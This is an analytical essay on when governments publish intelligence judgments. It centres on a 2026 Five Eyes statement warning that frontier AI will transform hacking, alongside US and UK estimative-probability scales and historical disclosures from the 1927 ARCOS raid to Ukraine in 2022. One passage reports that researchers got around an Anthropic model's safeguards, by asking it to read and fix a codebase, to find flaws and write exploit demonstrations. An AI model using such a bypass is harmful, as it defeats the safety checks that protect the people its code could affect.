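# When governments publicly release intelligence judgments about AI capability threats

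## What a public intelligence judgment is, and what the Five Eyes said about AI

An intelligence judgment is a conclusion that an intelligence agency draws from its information. Agencies write most of their judgments for ministers, officials and generals, and keep them secret. Sometimes a government publishes one, perhaps to warn the public, win support for a policy or embarrass an adversary. Often it publishes the conclusion but withholds the reports behind it, so people outside government must decide how much to believe a claim they cannot check.

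Governments now make claims of this sort about artificial intelligence. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued *The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now*, a three-page statement to business leaders. They forecast that frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time, would transform both hacking and the defence against it. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, but they published no evidence for this.

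### The statement and its signatories

The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of those five countries. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War, and its core is still signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Each country has a signals intelligence agency with an arm that helps others defend their networks, and five of the six signatories lead those arms. Stephanie Crowe heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate. Rajiv Gupta heads the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment. Catriona Robinson leads New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the Government Communications Security Bureau. Richard Horne leads Britain's NCSC, part of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). David Imbordino directs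 cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. The sixth signatory, Nick Andersen, is acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body that protects government networks and critical infrastructure and does not spy.

Their text mixes forecasts, claims about the present and advice. These need different kinds of support, so it helps to pull them apart.

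The main forecast, two sentences long, is that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and that this will fundamentally change attack and defence within months. Almost every term in it is vague. The agencies do not say who anticipates this, which industry they mean (AI developers, security firms, or the banks and utilities that have to defend themselves), or what that industry currently expects. "Months" could mean two or twenty. Near the end they add that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", which is weaker still, because "can" allows that they may not. Their other forecasts are that breaches will occur and that new zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix) will emerge. Both are close to certain and would have been in any recent year.

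The claims about the present are firmer. The agencies wrote that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. They also wrote, "Adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively." An agency could support a claim like that today with a described incident, a named hacking group or a measurement of how fast attackers now exploit new flaws, but the statement includes no such evidence.

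Advice fills most of the three pages. The agencies advise organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with old software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse their response to a breach. They also advise organisations to use AI in their own defence. The agencies concede that the five practical actions "are not new, but are now urgent". If the advice is old, the only new reason to follow it faster is the forecast, which has the least evidence behind it of anything in the document.

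The agencies name no AI model, developer, state or criminal group, and they cite no incident, test result or earlier assessment of their own. They give no probability for the forecast and do not indicate how confident they are in it. They also give no date by which the change should have happened, and do not say what would show the forecast to be wrong.

News outlets drew different predictions from the same words. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) said the best models could outsmart prevailing security know-how within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, an article in the American trade press, said the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to be broadly available to the public within the year. The first prediction is about what the models can do, and the second is about who will have them. The agencies did not make the second claim, but their sentence can reasonably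 be read either way, so anyone checking the forecast in 2027 would first have to choose a reading.

### The months around it

The agencies did not say what had prompted the warning, but the Straits Times connected it with an announcement by the American AI company Anthropic. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, a programme with Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large firms to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said it did so because of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose capabilities it believed "could reshape cybersecurity". Two months later, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. The count of flaws comes from the company that makes the model, but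 other people can examine the flaws themselves. The June statement includes no comparable count.

On 9 June Anthropic released two models: Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, for everyone else. Three days later the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The government had not released the letter when the law and policy site Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic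 "Export Controls Directive"*.

Anthropic gave more detail after the government lifted the controls on 30 June. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It had made much the same argument on 12 June, when it outlined the technique (asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws) and named one other model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as equally capable. In the later account, it also identified who had written the report and named eight models that could write the demonstration.

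When the six agency heads published their statement, both models were offline by order of one of the five governments, which had not made its grounds public. The agencies mentioned neither the models nor the order, but they urged companies to adopt AI tools for defence.

The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the same five countries took up the subject in Sydney on 25 and 26 August, and the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2026) has a section on AI and national security. The ministers committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models" and compared lessons from exercises in which officials had talked through an AI emergency. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, but did not publish those characteristics. Elsewhere in the communiqué they attributed the growth of online scams largely to AI-enabled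 technology and more dispersed criminal groups, without giving figures for either. The communiqué is clearly not an intelligence assessment, because ministers signed it and it is full of commitments. The June statement is harder to classify, and classifying it depends on what intelligence agencies count as a judgment.

### Judgments, evidence and estimative language

The American definition of an intelligence judgment is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts must keep underlying intelligence information, assumptions and judgments separate on the page. The underlying information is the evidence, such as an intercepted call, a satellite photograph, an agent's report or a newspaper article. Analysts use assumptions to frame an argument or fill a gap in the information.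 Judgments are the conclusions they reach from both.

In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the evidence included satellite photographs of field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition near the border. Dylan and Maguire (2022) observe in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* that it would have been strange to assemble all this for a bluff, which is an assumption about how armies behave. The judgment was that Russia would probably invade. Someone could have accepted the photographs as genuine and still rejected the judgment by disputing the assumption, and plenty of people did doubt that an invasion was coming. When a government publishes only its judgment, outsiders cannot challenge it in this way because they cannot tell which part of the reasoning they would be disagreeing with.

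Defence Intelligence, the British defence ministry's intelligence organisation, calls judgments about the past and present "insight" and judgments about the future "foresight". "Adversaries are already using AI" would be insight, and the timeline of months would be foresight.

Both kinds are uncertain, so agencies use estimative language, a set of standard words tied to ranges of probability. Defence Intelligence devised a British scale in the early 2000s. The current version belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post with a small team in the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The Organisation says PHIA maintains the standards of more than 1,700 analysts across government. The British scale below comes from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the American one from ODNI.

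| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
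| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scales are similar but do not match. An American analyst may call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more worrying. The British scale also has gaps between its bands, and a chance of exactly 50% falls into one. Agencies writing a joint text have to settle on one scale or explain both, which may be one reason the June statement uses neither.

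Along with the probability of an event, agencies state their confidence in the estimate, meaning how solid its basis is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also give even odds that a secretive government will hold an election next year, but with low confidence, because the estimate rests on two old reports and could change quickly. PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low. Analysts base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

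The American levels have the same three names, but the directive never defines them. It does bar analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse the two. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, reviewed the use of the levels in a research paper, NIU (2024), and found that agencies agreed on the three labels but disagreed about how to assign them. The two measures also depend on each other, because weak information cannot support near-certainty. In the paper's example, an analyst could reasonably judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade. The university also noted that the October 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be badly wrong,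 used confidence language without explaining it. An agency that uses the labels can still do poor analysis, but it has committed to something that others can later check against the outcome.

Britain's Common Analytical Standards (PHIA, 2025) require a judgment to be falsifiable, meaning that events could in principle prove it wrong, and to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Analysts must also keep a version that cites the main evidence for each judgment and any evidence against it. Under those rules, the June forecast might have read something like: "It is highly likely that by the end of June 2027 at least one publicly available AI model will be able to break into a typical company network without human help. We have moderate confidence in this, because we have tested only three models." This example is invented, and the agencies might well reject its content. But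 a reader would know in July 2027 whether the forecast had come true, and would already know its main weakness.

### Disclosure, leaks and selective declassification

A disclosure is an authorised release of intelligence or of conclusions based on it, whereas a leak is unauthorised. An official who leaks usually expects to stay anonymous, and the government can deny the story or refuse to discuss it. A government that discloses intelligence makes the claim in its own name and takes the blame if the claim is wrong.

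What lawyers call a plant falls between the two. *Spinning Secrets*, Dudding's *Yale Law Journal* study of how American presidents release secrets, describes plants as authorised disclosures that officials pass to chosen reporters without attribution. The material stays classified, and the government can get its message out while still being able to disown it.

Dudding's main subject is selective declassification, which looks much like honest disclosure to outsiders. In her definition, someone with the authority to declassify material releases a limited set of it to a chosen audience, for a self-serving political purpose, and intentionally creates a misleading impression. The misleading impression does the harm. Days before Congress voted on the use of force against Iraq in 2002, the Bush administration released an unclassified summary of the intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons. The summary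 left out the dissents in the classified version and overstated its conclusions. The public did not see the full estimate until 2004, well into the war, and even then it was heavily redacted. The category is hard to use in practice because readers can recognise a selective declassification for certain only after the withheld material comes out. Until then, they can do little more than notice that everything released supports what the government wants, and be wary.

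The June statement is a disclosure in form, since six officials signed it and their agencies posted it on their own websites. It is not a selective declassification, because nobody declassified anything. Dudding's worry still applies, because readers cannot know whether the agencies held information that pointed the other way, or whether analysts in one country thought the timeline too short. The signatories describe themselves as "united in our call to action", but this does not mean that all six would put the same probability on the forecast.

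### Three grades of released intelligence

Disclosures also differ in how much they reveal, and Dylan and Maguire sort them into three grades. Raw intelligence is the material as collected, such as a satellite image or the audio of an intercepted conversation. Finished intelligence is a report in which analysts assess such material. Intelligence-led communications, or intelligence-led statements, give the findings of an assessment without the assessment itself.

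The American ambassador Adlai Stevenson released something close to raw intelligence in 1962, when he showed the United Nations U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The United States did so again in 1983, when it published recordings of Soviet pilots' conversations after the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner. The British government published finished intelligence in 2013, when it released the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of chemical weapons use in Syria. The simplest intelligence-led statement is probably Britain's public terrorist threat level, which gives the level of danger in a single word while the reasoning stays secret. Dylan and Maguire also class most of what London and Washington released before the invasion of Ukraine as intelligence-led statements, apart from the satellite images and some confidential briefings to journalists.

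At each lower grade, the government exposes less about how it collects its information and gives the audience less to check. With a photograph, other experts can check the shadows and the location. With a finished report, they can at least follow the argument and look for gaps. With an intelligence-led statement, they have only the speaker's word. In February 2022 Ned Price, a State Department spokesman, told reporters that Russia was considering a faked video as a pretext for war. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. "I just delivered it," Price replied. Lee answered that Price had made a series of allegations. Both descriptions were fair, because Price had passed on a finding that the government had cleared for release, but had given Lee nothing he could examine.

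Intelligence-led statements can still include estimative language. British releases on Ukraine often used phrases such as "highly likely", and Dylan and Maguire note that public use of such formal wording had become common over the preceding five years. In the June statement, the agencies did not say how likely they thought their forecast was. Secrecy does not explain the omission, because they could have given a likelihood without revealing any source.

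### What kind of document the June statement is

The June statement does not contain a proper intelligence judgment by the agencies' own professional rules. Its forecast has a rough hypothesis and a rough timeframe ("months"), but no probability or confidence rating, and it is hard to think of an event that would refute it. PHIA tells analysts to avoid wording that implies a judgment without making clear what it is, and the sentence about assumptions that "can become outdated" fits that description. ODNI also asks analysts to set out alternative hypotheses, especially when they forecast. An obvious one here is that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. The agencies expect AI to speed up threats and to improve defence "over time", which hints that attackers will be ahead for a while, but they do not argue the point.

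Those rules apply to analytic products, though, meaning the papers analysts write for officials and ministers. Failing the test does not make a three-page message to company boards false or badly founded. The message may be a different kind of document, and there are three plausible views of which kind.

One reading is that the statement is based on intelligence that was removed before publication. The best reason to think so is who signed it. Dylan and Maguire describe the British NCSC and its counterparts in allied countries as "vectors for filtering intelligence from the secret world" of agencies like GCHQ to businesses and the public, so passing on sanitised findings is part of their job. The content also offers some support. A signals intelligence agency would try to find out what foreign hackers are doing with AI, and the agencies would presumably need to know something that industry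 does not to predict that models will exceed industry's expectations. But the agencies never say that the statement is based on intelligence. As CyberScoop observed, they do not specifically cite secret sources or methods for their conclusion, and they did not use the phrases with which governments usually signal that a claim rests on intelligence, such as "we assess" or "intelligence indicates".

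The statement could also be read as a policy appeal. The agencies call it a "call to action", and the New Zealand agency used that phrase in the title of its release. They address boards and executives, mostly in the imperative, and promise that leaders who act now will "build confidence with customers, partners, and investors", which is not how analysts write about a threat. ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate a policy, but advocacy is the whole purpose here. A policy appeal wouldn't be expected to give probabilities, so their absence is unsurprising. But the forecast is still a factual claim, and readers may reasonably ask who assessed the evidence for it.

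The remaining candidate is expert opinion published by intelligence agencies, based on knowledge of computer security and experience with the latest models, with little or no secret information. The best evidence is a press release from New Zealand's NCSC, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), which says the agency "is accessing frontier AI models", working with the companies that provide them, and talking to vendors who have tested them. Other governments had access too. According to Anthropic, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Someone with that kind of access could honestly predict, without any secret intelligence, that industry would be surprised. CyberScoop also found that much of the agencies' reasoning matched what independent experts had been warning of for months.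 This reading doesn't explain the sentence about adversaries well, because testing a model can show what attackers could do with it but not that they are doing it.

Different candidates may well fit different sentences. The advice is plainly an appeal. The forecast looks most like expert opinion from people with early access to the models, and the New Zealand release is the only direct evidence on this from any of the six agencies. The claim about adversaries is the most likely of the three to draw on secret intelligence, but the agencies could also have taken it from AI developers and security companies, which watch attackers too.

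On a looser definition, the whole document counts as an intelligence-led statement because people took it for one. CyberScoop's headline began "Intel agencies", and the Straits Times attributed the warning to a "spy alliance". The signatories almost certainly expected this, since five of them signed beneath the names of signals intelligence agencies. Those names gave the warning the authority of secret knowledge without the signatories having to claim any.

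What outsiders can fairly ask the agencies to publish depends on where the forecast came from. If it came from intercepted communications, the agencies had a reason to withhold the evidence and could have added at most a probability and a confidence level. If it came from testing commercial models, they could have published at least a summary of the results, with the developers' agreement. Anthropic did something similar eight days later when it listed the models that could reproduce Amazon's findings.

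## What governments hope to gain by publishing

Agencies usually keep intelligence secret because an adversary who learns what a government knows can often work out how it found out. Dylan and Maguire identify four motives for publishing anyway: to build support for the government's own policy, prompt its allies to act, make the people it warns more resilient, and incriminate an adversary. These motives involve different audiences, so a release can fail with one audience and work with another.

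### Four motives

Governments that publish intelligence to win support often do so after they have acted. In 1927 British police raided the Soviet trade mission in London and found little to justify the raid. Under criticism, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the raid was a response to Soviet espionage and subversion. He was also defending a much bigger step, breaking off diplomatic relations with Moscow. He quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams as proof, and the Soviet government promptly changed its codes.

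A government that wants an ally to act usually shares its intelligence privately first. During the First World War, Britain decrypted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered to support Mexico's claims to American territory if Mexico entered the war. In 1917 British officials showed it to the Americans in confidence, hoping to bring them into the war. President Woodrow Wilson's government later published it to win support from the American public.

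Governments warn people who may get hurt in order to build resilience. American agencies write "tearlines", portions of a secret report approved for readers who may not see the rest. Pfaff and Ripley (2024), in *Unveiling Public Safety*, a paper from the National Intelligence University, describe how agencies used tearlines to pass on terrorist threats after a 2004 law reformed American intelligence. They credit this kind of sharing with helping security services and technology companies take down Islamic State propaganda. Such a warning has to reach the right people in time and contain something they can act on, but it does not have to prove anyone's guilt.

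Dylan and Maguire consider incrimination perhaps the most common motive. The United States released its recordings of Soviet pilots in 1983 to incriminate Moscow, which was denying that it had shot down a Korean airliner. Moscow responded by releasing details of an American surveillance flight that had supposedly provoked the pilots. It also recovered the airliner's flight recorder and kept it secret for a decade.

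### When publication is the threat

Israel has developed a harsher use of publication, which Riemer and Sobelman (2019), international relations scholars and veterans of Israel's military intelligence, describe in *Coercive Disclosure*. In a coercive disclosure, a government publishes an adversary's secrets to make it change its behaviour. The publication itself is the threat, so the government need not add an ultimatum. The adversary can see that someone has penetrated its plans, that the exposed sites or people may be attacked, and that more releases may follow if it carries on. It must also move equipment, look for the leak and wonder which of its own people to trust. A private warning would be easier to ignore because nobody else would know about it.

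Clandestine groups should be especially vulnerable to disclosure, since they depend on secrecy to survive. In 2011 Israeli officers gave the *Washington Post* a map of 950 installations belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group backed by Iran. Israel would have bombed many of them if war had broken out that day. The army revealed these targets in the hope of avoiding a war, and some in the Israeli defence establishment were appalled.

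Riemer and Sobelman's main case is Israel's campaign against Hezbollah's precision-guided missiles. In 2017 the head of Israeli military intelligence said publicly that Iran was setting up factories for precision weapons in Lebanon, and press reports of a possible Israeli strike caused something of a war scare. That September the chief of staff said that Lebanon had no precision capability that threatened Israel's strategic assets, which suggested the project had stalled. By early 2018 the project was back in the news. In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the United Nations General Assembly a map of Beirut marking three sites where, he said, Hezbollah was converting ordinary rockets into precision missiles.

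Hezbollah cleared the three sites within days and had to find new ones, according to a senior Israeli intelligence official whom Riemer and Sobelman cite. That official had an interest in the campaign looking successful, but even by this account Israel gained only a delay. Hezbollah continued the project, and the international pressure Israel had hoped for was limited.

Riemer and Sobelman conclude that disclosure is often not enough on its own and has more potential when a government combines it with credible threats and force. In Lebanon, Israel made threats but did not follow them with military action, because Hezbollah had promised severe retaliation for any attack. In Syria, Israel was already bombing, so the implied threat was easier to believe when it published the names and faces of Hezbollah's organisers there. *Coercive disclosure* (2023), a longer journal article, adds that the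 method can fail, or only partly succeed, against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public and international pressure.

Disclosure can also hurt the government that uses it. *First an Inch* (2022), an article from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), lists weakened deterrence, escalation and ridicule among the risks. In *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, Riemer and Podeh (2026) re-examined Israel's campaign in the early 1960s against German scientists who were helping Egypt build missiles. They found that such campaigns can achieve less than intended, have unintended effects, or backfire diplomatically.

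### The releases before the invasion of Ukraine

The largest recent test of all these motives came in the four months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Riemer set out the sequence a month later in INSS's *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*. The main releases were these:

| Date | Who released it, and how | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Ukrainian military intelligence, with a map | Russian troops were gathering, and could attack from several directions |
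| 3 December | US intelligence, through the *Washington Post*, with commercial satellite images | Russia was planning an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops |
| January 2022 | White House press secretary, in a statement | Russia was preparing a fake attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine as a pretext for war |
| Late January | British Foreign Office, in a statement | Russian intelligence was preparing a puppet government for Kyiv |
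| Early February | US State Department, in a statement | Russia was considering a faked video as a pretext |
| 13 February | An unnamed senior American official | Putin would give the order on 16 February |
| After 16 February | US and British intelligence, in statements | Russia's announced withdrawal was false, and its force had reached 150,000 |

These intelligence-led statements, along with a few maps and satellite images, were only the public part of the campaign. In early November CIA director William Burns had flown to Moscow to tell Putin privately how much Washington knew. American officials were also giving classified briefings in NATO capitals. A commentary from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, treats the briefings and the public releases as two pillars of one strategy.

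It is not entirely clear what the British and American governments hoped to gain by releasing intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine. On 25 January Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the British Parliament about "compelling intelligence" on Russian plans and presented its release as part of "credible deterrence". Days before the invasion President Joe Biden described a smaller aim, "to remove any reason Russia may give to justify invading Ukraine". The January releases had already targeted Russian pretexts, so this aim was not new. But Biden stressed it when deterrence was visibly failing, and a government in that position has an obvious reason to emphasize a smaller aim.

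Scholars also rank the aims differently. Dylan and Maguire put incrimination first. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, thinks the main goal was to convince doubtful allies and that deterrence was secondary. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, treats deterrence as the overall policy and identifies three purposes within it: countering Russian disinformation, uniting the allies, and reassuring NATO's eastern members that the United States would defend them.

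Riemer doubts that deterrence was the aim. He argues that Western governments published because they were unwilling to fight for Ukraine, and that if they had been prepared to fight, they would have protected their best sources for use in the war. This is a fair inference about how much they were willing to risk, but it does not show that they had no hope of deterring Putin. A government that has ruled out force might still publish intelligence as a deterrent because doing so is much less risky than fighting.

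### What the releases achieved

The published warnings did not deter Putin from invading Ukraine. Riemer argues that they gave him little reason to hold back. If he was bluffing to extract concessions, the warnings helped him by giving the world reason to take his threat seriously. If he had already decided to invade, damage to Russia's image was not going to stop him. Hezbollah, another determined opponent, had carried on with its missiles even though Israel backed its disclosures with open threats, whereas Western governments were not threatening to fight for Ukraine.

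Dylan and Maguire raise the possibility that exposure made it harder for Putin to back down without losing face. Riemer finds this unconvincing, arguing that Putin could have used the worldwide attention as leverage if he had been willing to compromise, and would otherwise have invaded anyway, though perhaps a little sooner. The question remains open without records from the Kremlin, but nothing in the sequence of events suggests that publication caused the war.

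The case that publishing spoils pretexts is stronger. According to Riemer, exposure apparently led Russia to cancel or at least change some covert operations, including the plan for a new government in Kyiv. Huminski also thinks the warnings may have stopped Russia from staging provocations, but only if Russia needed a pretext and intended it mainly for Western viewers. If Putin would have invaded without one, spoiling it changed little except the story people heard about the war.

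Russia still accused Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas, and Western leaders dismissed the charge. The official warnings may have made people more alert, but it is hard to say how much they added, because independent analysts working from public sources were also exposing Russian fabrications within days. Dylan and Maguire note that these analysts needed little further help from governments once they had started checking.

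It is even harder to tell whether the predicted operations were real. *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* (Harrington, 2022) uses the faked video as an example. If the video never appeared, the intelligence might have been wrong, or Russia might have dropped the plan because Washington had exposed it, and outsiders could not tell which. The failed prediction of an order on 16 February has the same problem. So when a government publishes a warning to prevent something and nothing happens, it can claim success whether or not anything was planned, and a sceptic can call the warning a false alarm.

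### Did publication unite the allies?

Supporters of disclosure make their strongest claims about its effect on allies. *Open Secrets*, from Stanford University's security studies centre, CISAC, credits the releases with allowing Washington to rally allies and coordinate tough sanctions quickly. Germany is the most useful test because its government started so far from the American position. In December and early January, the new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, spoke of a "new start" with Moscow and called the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia a private economic project. By mid-February, when the releases had become almost daily, he was warning of "serious consequences" and calling the genocide charge "ridiculous".

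The timing fits, but in those weeks Russia was also adding troops, commercial satellites were photographing them, and American diplomats were lobbying Berlin in private. Scholz also changed his position only partly. According to Dylan and Maguire, he would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline or promise Ukraine weapons until Russia recognised the two breakaway provinces and then invaded. They regard the releases as one source of pressure among several, which seems about right.

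A rival explanation is that the secret briefings persuaded allies. Rovner (2022), in *Intelligence and War*, points out that everyone could see the Russian build-up, but intelligent people still disagreed about what it meant. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have "a monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. NATO intelligence briefings reportedly changed French and German minds, but only on the eve of the war. Because months of public warnings had not done so, Rovner infers that the briefings contained more detailed evidence of Russia's plans.

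This is plausible, but outsiders don't know what the briefings contained, and published accounts conflict. Dylan and Maguire report that London and Washington privately shared far more detailed material, including raw reporting. Huminski reports that Washington withheld raw intercepts from many European allies, which added to suspicion in Paris and Berlin. Perhaps the accounts differ because some allies received more than others.

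Public and secret disclosure may also have worked on different people. Secret briefings can persuade ministers, but the public releases gave allied governments something to cite when explaining to voters why their gas bills were about to rise. They also gave legislators and journalists grounds for pressing those governments. Huminski claims more modestly that the campaign laid the groundwork for a faster response once the invasion came, which is easier to defend than CISAC's version. Even then, the invasion itself was surely the main cause. In 2014 Western governments exposed much less about Russian activity in Ukraine and responded much more weakly, but Russia's operation was also smaller and partly deniable, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of disclosure.

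Huminski judges the campaign markedly less successful outside the West, and considers China and India the most important audiences it failed to win over.

Some of the clearest evidence of benefits from publishing concerns resilience, though this was not the aim officials talked about most. Pfaff and Ripley report that the advance warnings allowed companies to plan evacuation routes out of Ukraine, line up alternative suppliers and work together on cyber defences. Part of their evidence is a panel of business leaders recalling what they had done, which is much weaker than a controlled study. These effects are still easier to check than deterrence, because outsiders can ask a company when and why it changed suppliers but cannot ask Putin whether he cancelled an operation.

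In 2022, Dylan and Maguire expected that policymakers would want to disclose intelligence publicly again. Writing in 2026, Jones thinks disclosure will keep a role in diplomacy but will not become routine.

### Motives for the June 2026 statement

The Five Eyes warning about AI came a month before Jones's study and had little in common with the Ukraine releases. There was no invasion to prevent or government to shame. The agencies did not incriminate anyone, because they referred only to "adversaries". They also could not have been coercing anyone in Riemer and Sobelman's sense, because they exposed no secret.

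The declared motive of the Five Eyes statement is resilience, and most of the text is advice consistent with that aim. In its summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate warned of financial loss and regulatory penalties as well as disruption, which are the consequences most likely to hold a board's attention.

A government's declared motive for publishing may be incomplete or even false, but it is on record, so readers can compare it with the content of the statement, and here the two match. Other motives are possible, though the evidence for them varies. Some appear in the text itself. Others are inferred only from the statement's convenient timing, which is weak evidence because almost any moment is convenient for somebody.

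The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the American posting of the document, devotes a section to calling for the use of AI tools in defence. After the claim about adversaries, the agencies add, "Defenders must do the same." They present this as a way to become more resilient, so it is not really a competing motive. It would also benefit companies that sell AI security tools, but that does not show that the agencies intended to help them.

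The agencies also ask for money in the statement, though not for themselves. They urge leaders to give their own cyber security chiefs "authority and resources". Officials know that a frightening forecast could also help an agency argue for a bigger budget. The statement itself is not evidence either way, so showing that this was a motive would require budget papers that cite the forecast or an account from someone involved in drafting it.

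Aligning allies is an unlikely reason to publish, at least within the Five Eyes, because the six agency heads had to agree on the wording before they could sign it. They may have hoped to influence other friendly governments, as the United States had tried to do before on technology policy. Dylan and Maguire describe how the first Trump administration used intelligence, in public and in private, to press Britain and other European allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks. The administration named a company and wanted allies to make a specific decision, whereas the agencies asked nothing of foreign governments in June 2026. When the five countries' ministers took up the issue of access to frontier models in August, they may have been building on the warning or simply dealing with the same problem.

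The suspicion that the agencies wanted to justify controls on AI models rests mainly on timing. They published while the US order against Anthropic's two newest models was still in force. A warning that such models would soon transform hacking was useful to anyone defending the restrictions, and two of the six signatories work for the government that imposed them. But the agencies did not mention controls, and they urged companies to use more AI. The timing would also fit the opposite motive. The four other countries, whose defenders had just lost access to those models, may have wanted to put on record how badly defenders needed AI. The publication date cannot show which explanation is right, but the date of the first draft might. If the agencies had settled the text before 12 June, they cannot have written it to defend an order that Washington had not yet issued.

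## Why the evidence is left out

Evidence would have helped the six agencies with any of these motives, because a board is more likely to spend money on a threat that someone has demonstrated. When governments leave evidence out, their usual defence is that they must protect sources and methods, meaning the people, access and techniques by which they collect intelligence. In steps, the argument is this:

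1. The agency holds evidence for its judgment.
2. Showing the evidence would reveal how the agency got it.
3. The people it was watching would then change their behaviour, and the agency would lose its access.
4. The access is worth more than the extra persuasion that the evidence would bring.
5. So the agency should publish the judgment alone.

The argument for withholding evidence is sometimes plainly right, but governments can also easily invoke it when it doesn't apply, because outsiders cannot inspect the evidence. The best tests are old cases in which the secrets have since become public.

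### What the ARCOS raid cost

The raid that Baldwin had to defend took place on 12 May 1927, at the London headquarters that the Soviet trade mission shared with ARCOS, a Soviet trading company. The police were looking for a missing confidential official document. Twelve days later an MP asked Baldwin whether they had found it, and he answered "No, Sir", according to Hansard (1927), the record of parliamentary debates.

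The police had found other papers, including letters to communist organisations and a list of secret addresses. These incriminated the trade delegation, but Baldwin wanted to blame the Soviet government itself, so he used its telegrams. In one, sent a month before the raid, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London doubted that anyone would raid his embassy but suggested holding back sensitive post as a precaution. While reading out another, Baldwin mentioned that one word was missing. This suggested codebreaking, because codebreakers often fail to recover a word or two, while a stolen copy would probably have been complete.

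Hansard's *Documents Command Paper 2874* records that Foreign Secretary Austen Chamberlain then declined, "on grounds of public interest", to tell an MP how he had obtained telegrams between Moscow and Peking. The refusal can't have protected much, because the government had already printed the documents in a White Paper. A newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, noted that one telegram was dated 18 May. The police could not have seized it on 12 May, so the British were evidently still getting Soviet telegrams some other way.

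Moscow responded by moving to one-time pads, which are sheets of random numbers that clerks add to coded messages. If the numbers are truly random and clerks use each sheet only once, no codebreaker can read the result. Dylan and Maguire write that this change and the expulsion of the trade delegation greatly reduced Britain's ability to read high-grade Soviet diplomatic messages for two decades, though not those of the Red Army. For the next ten years, new codebreakers heard the story as a warning about indiscreet politicians.

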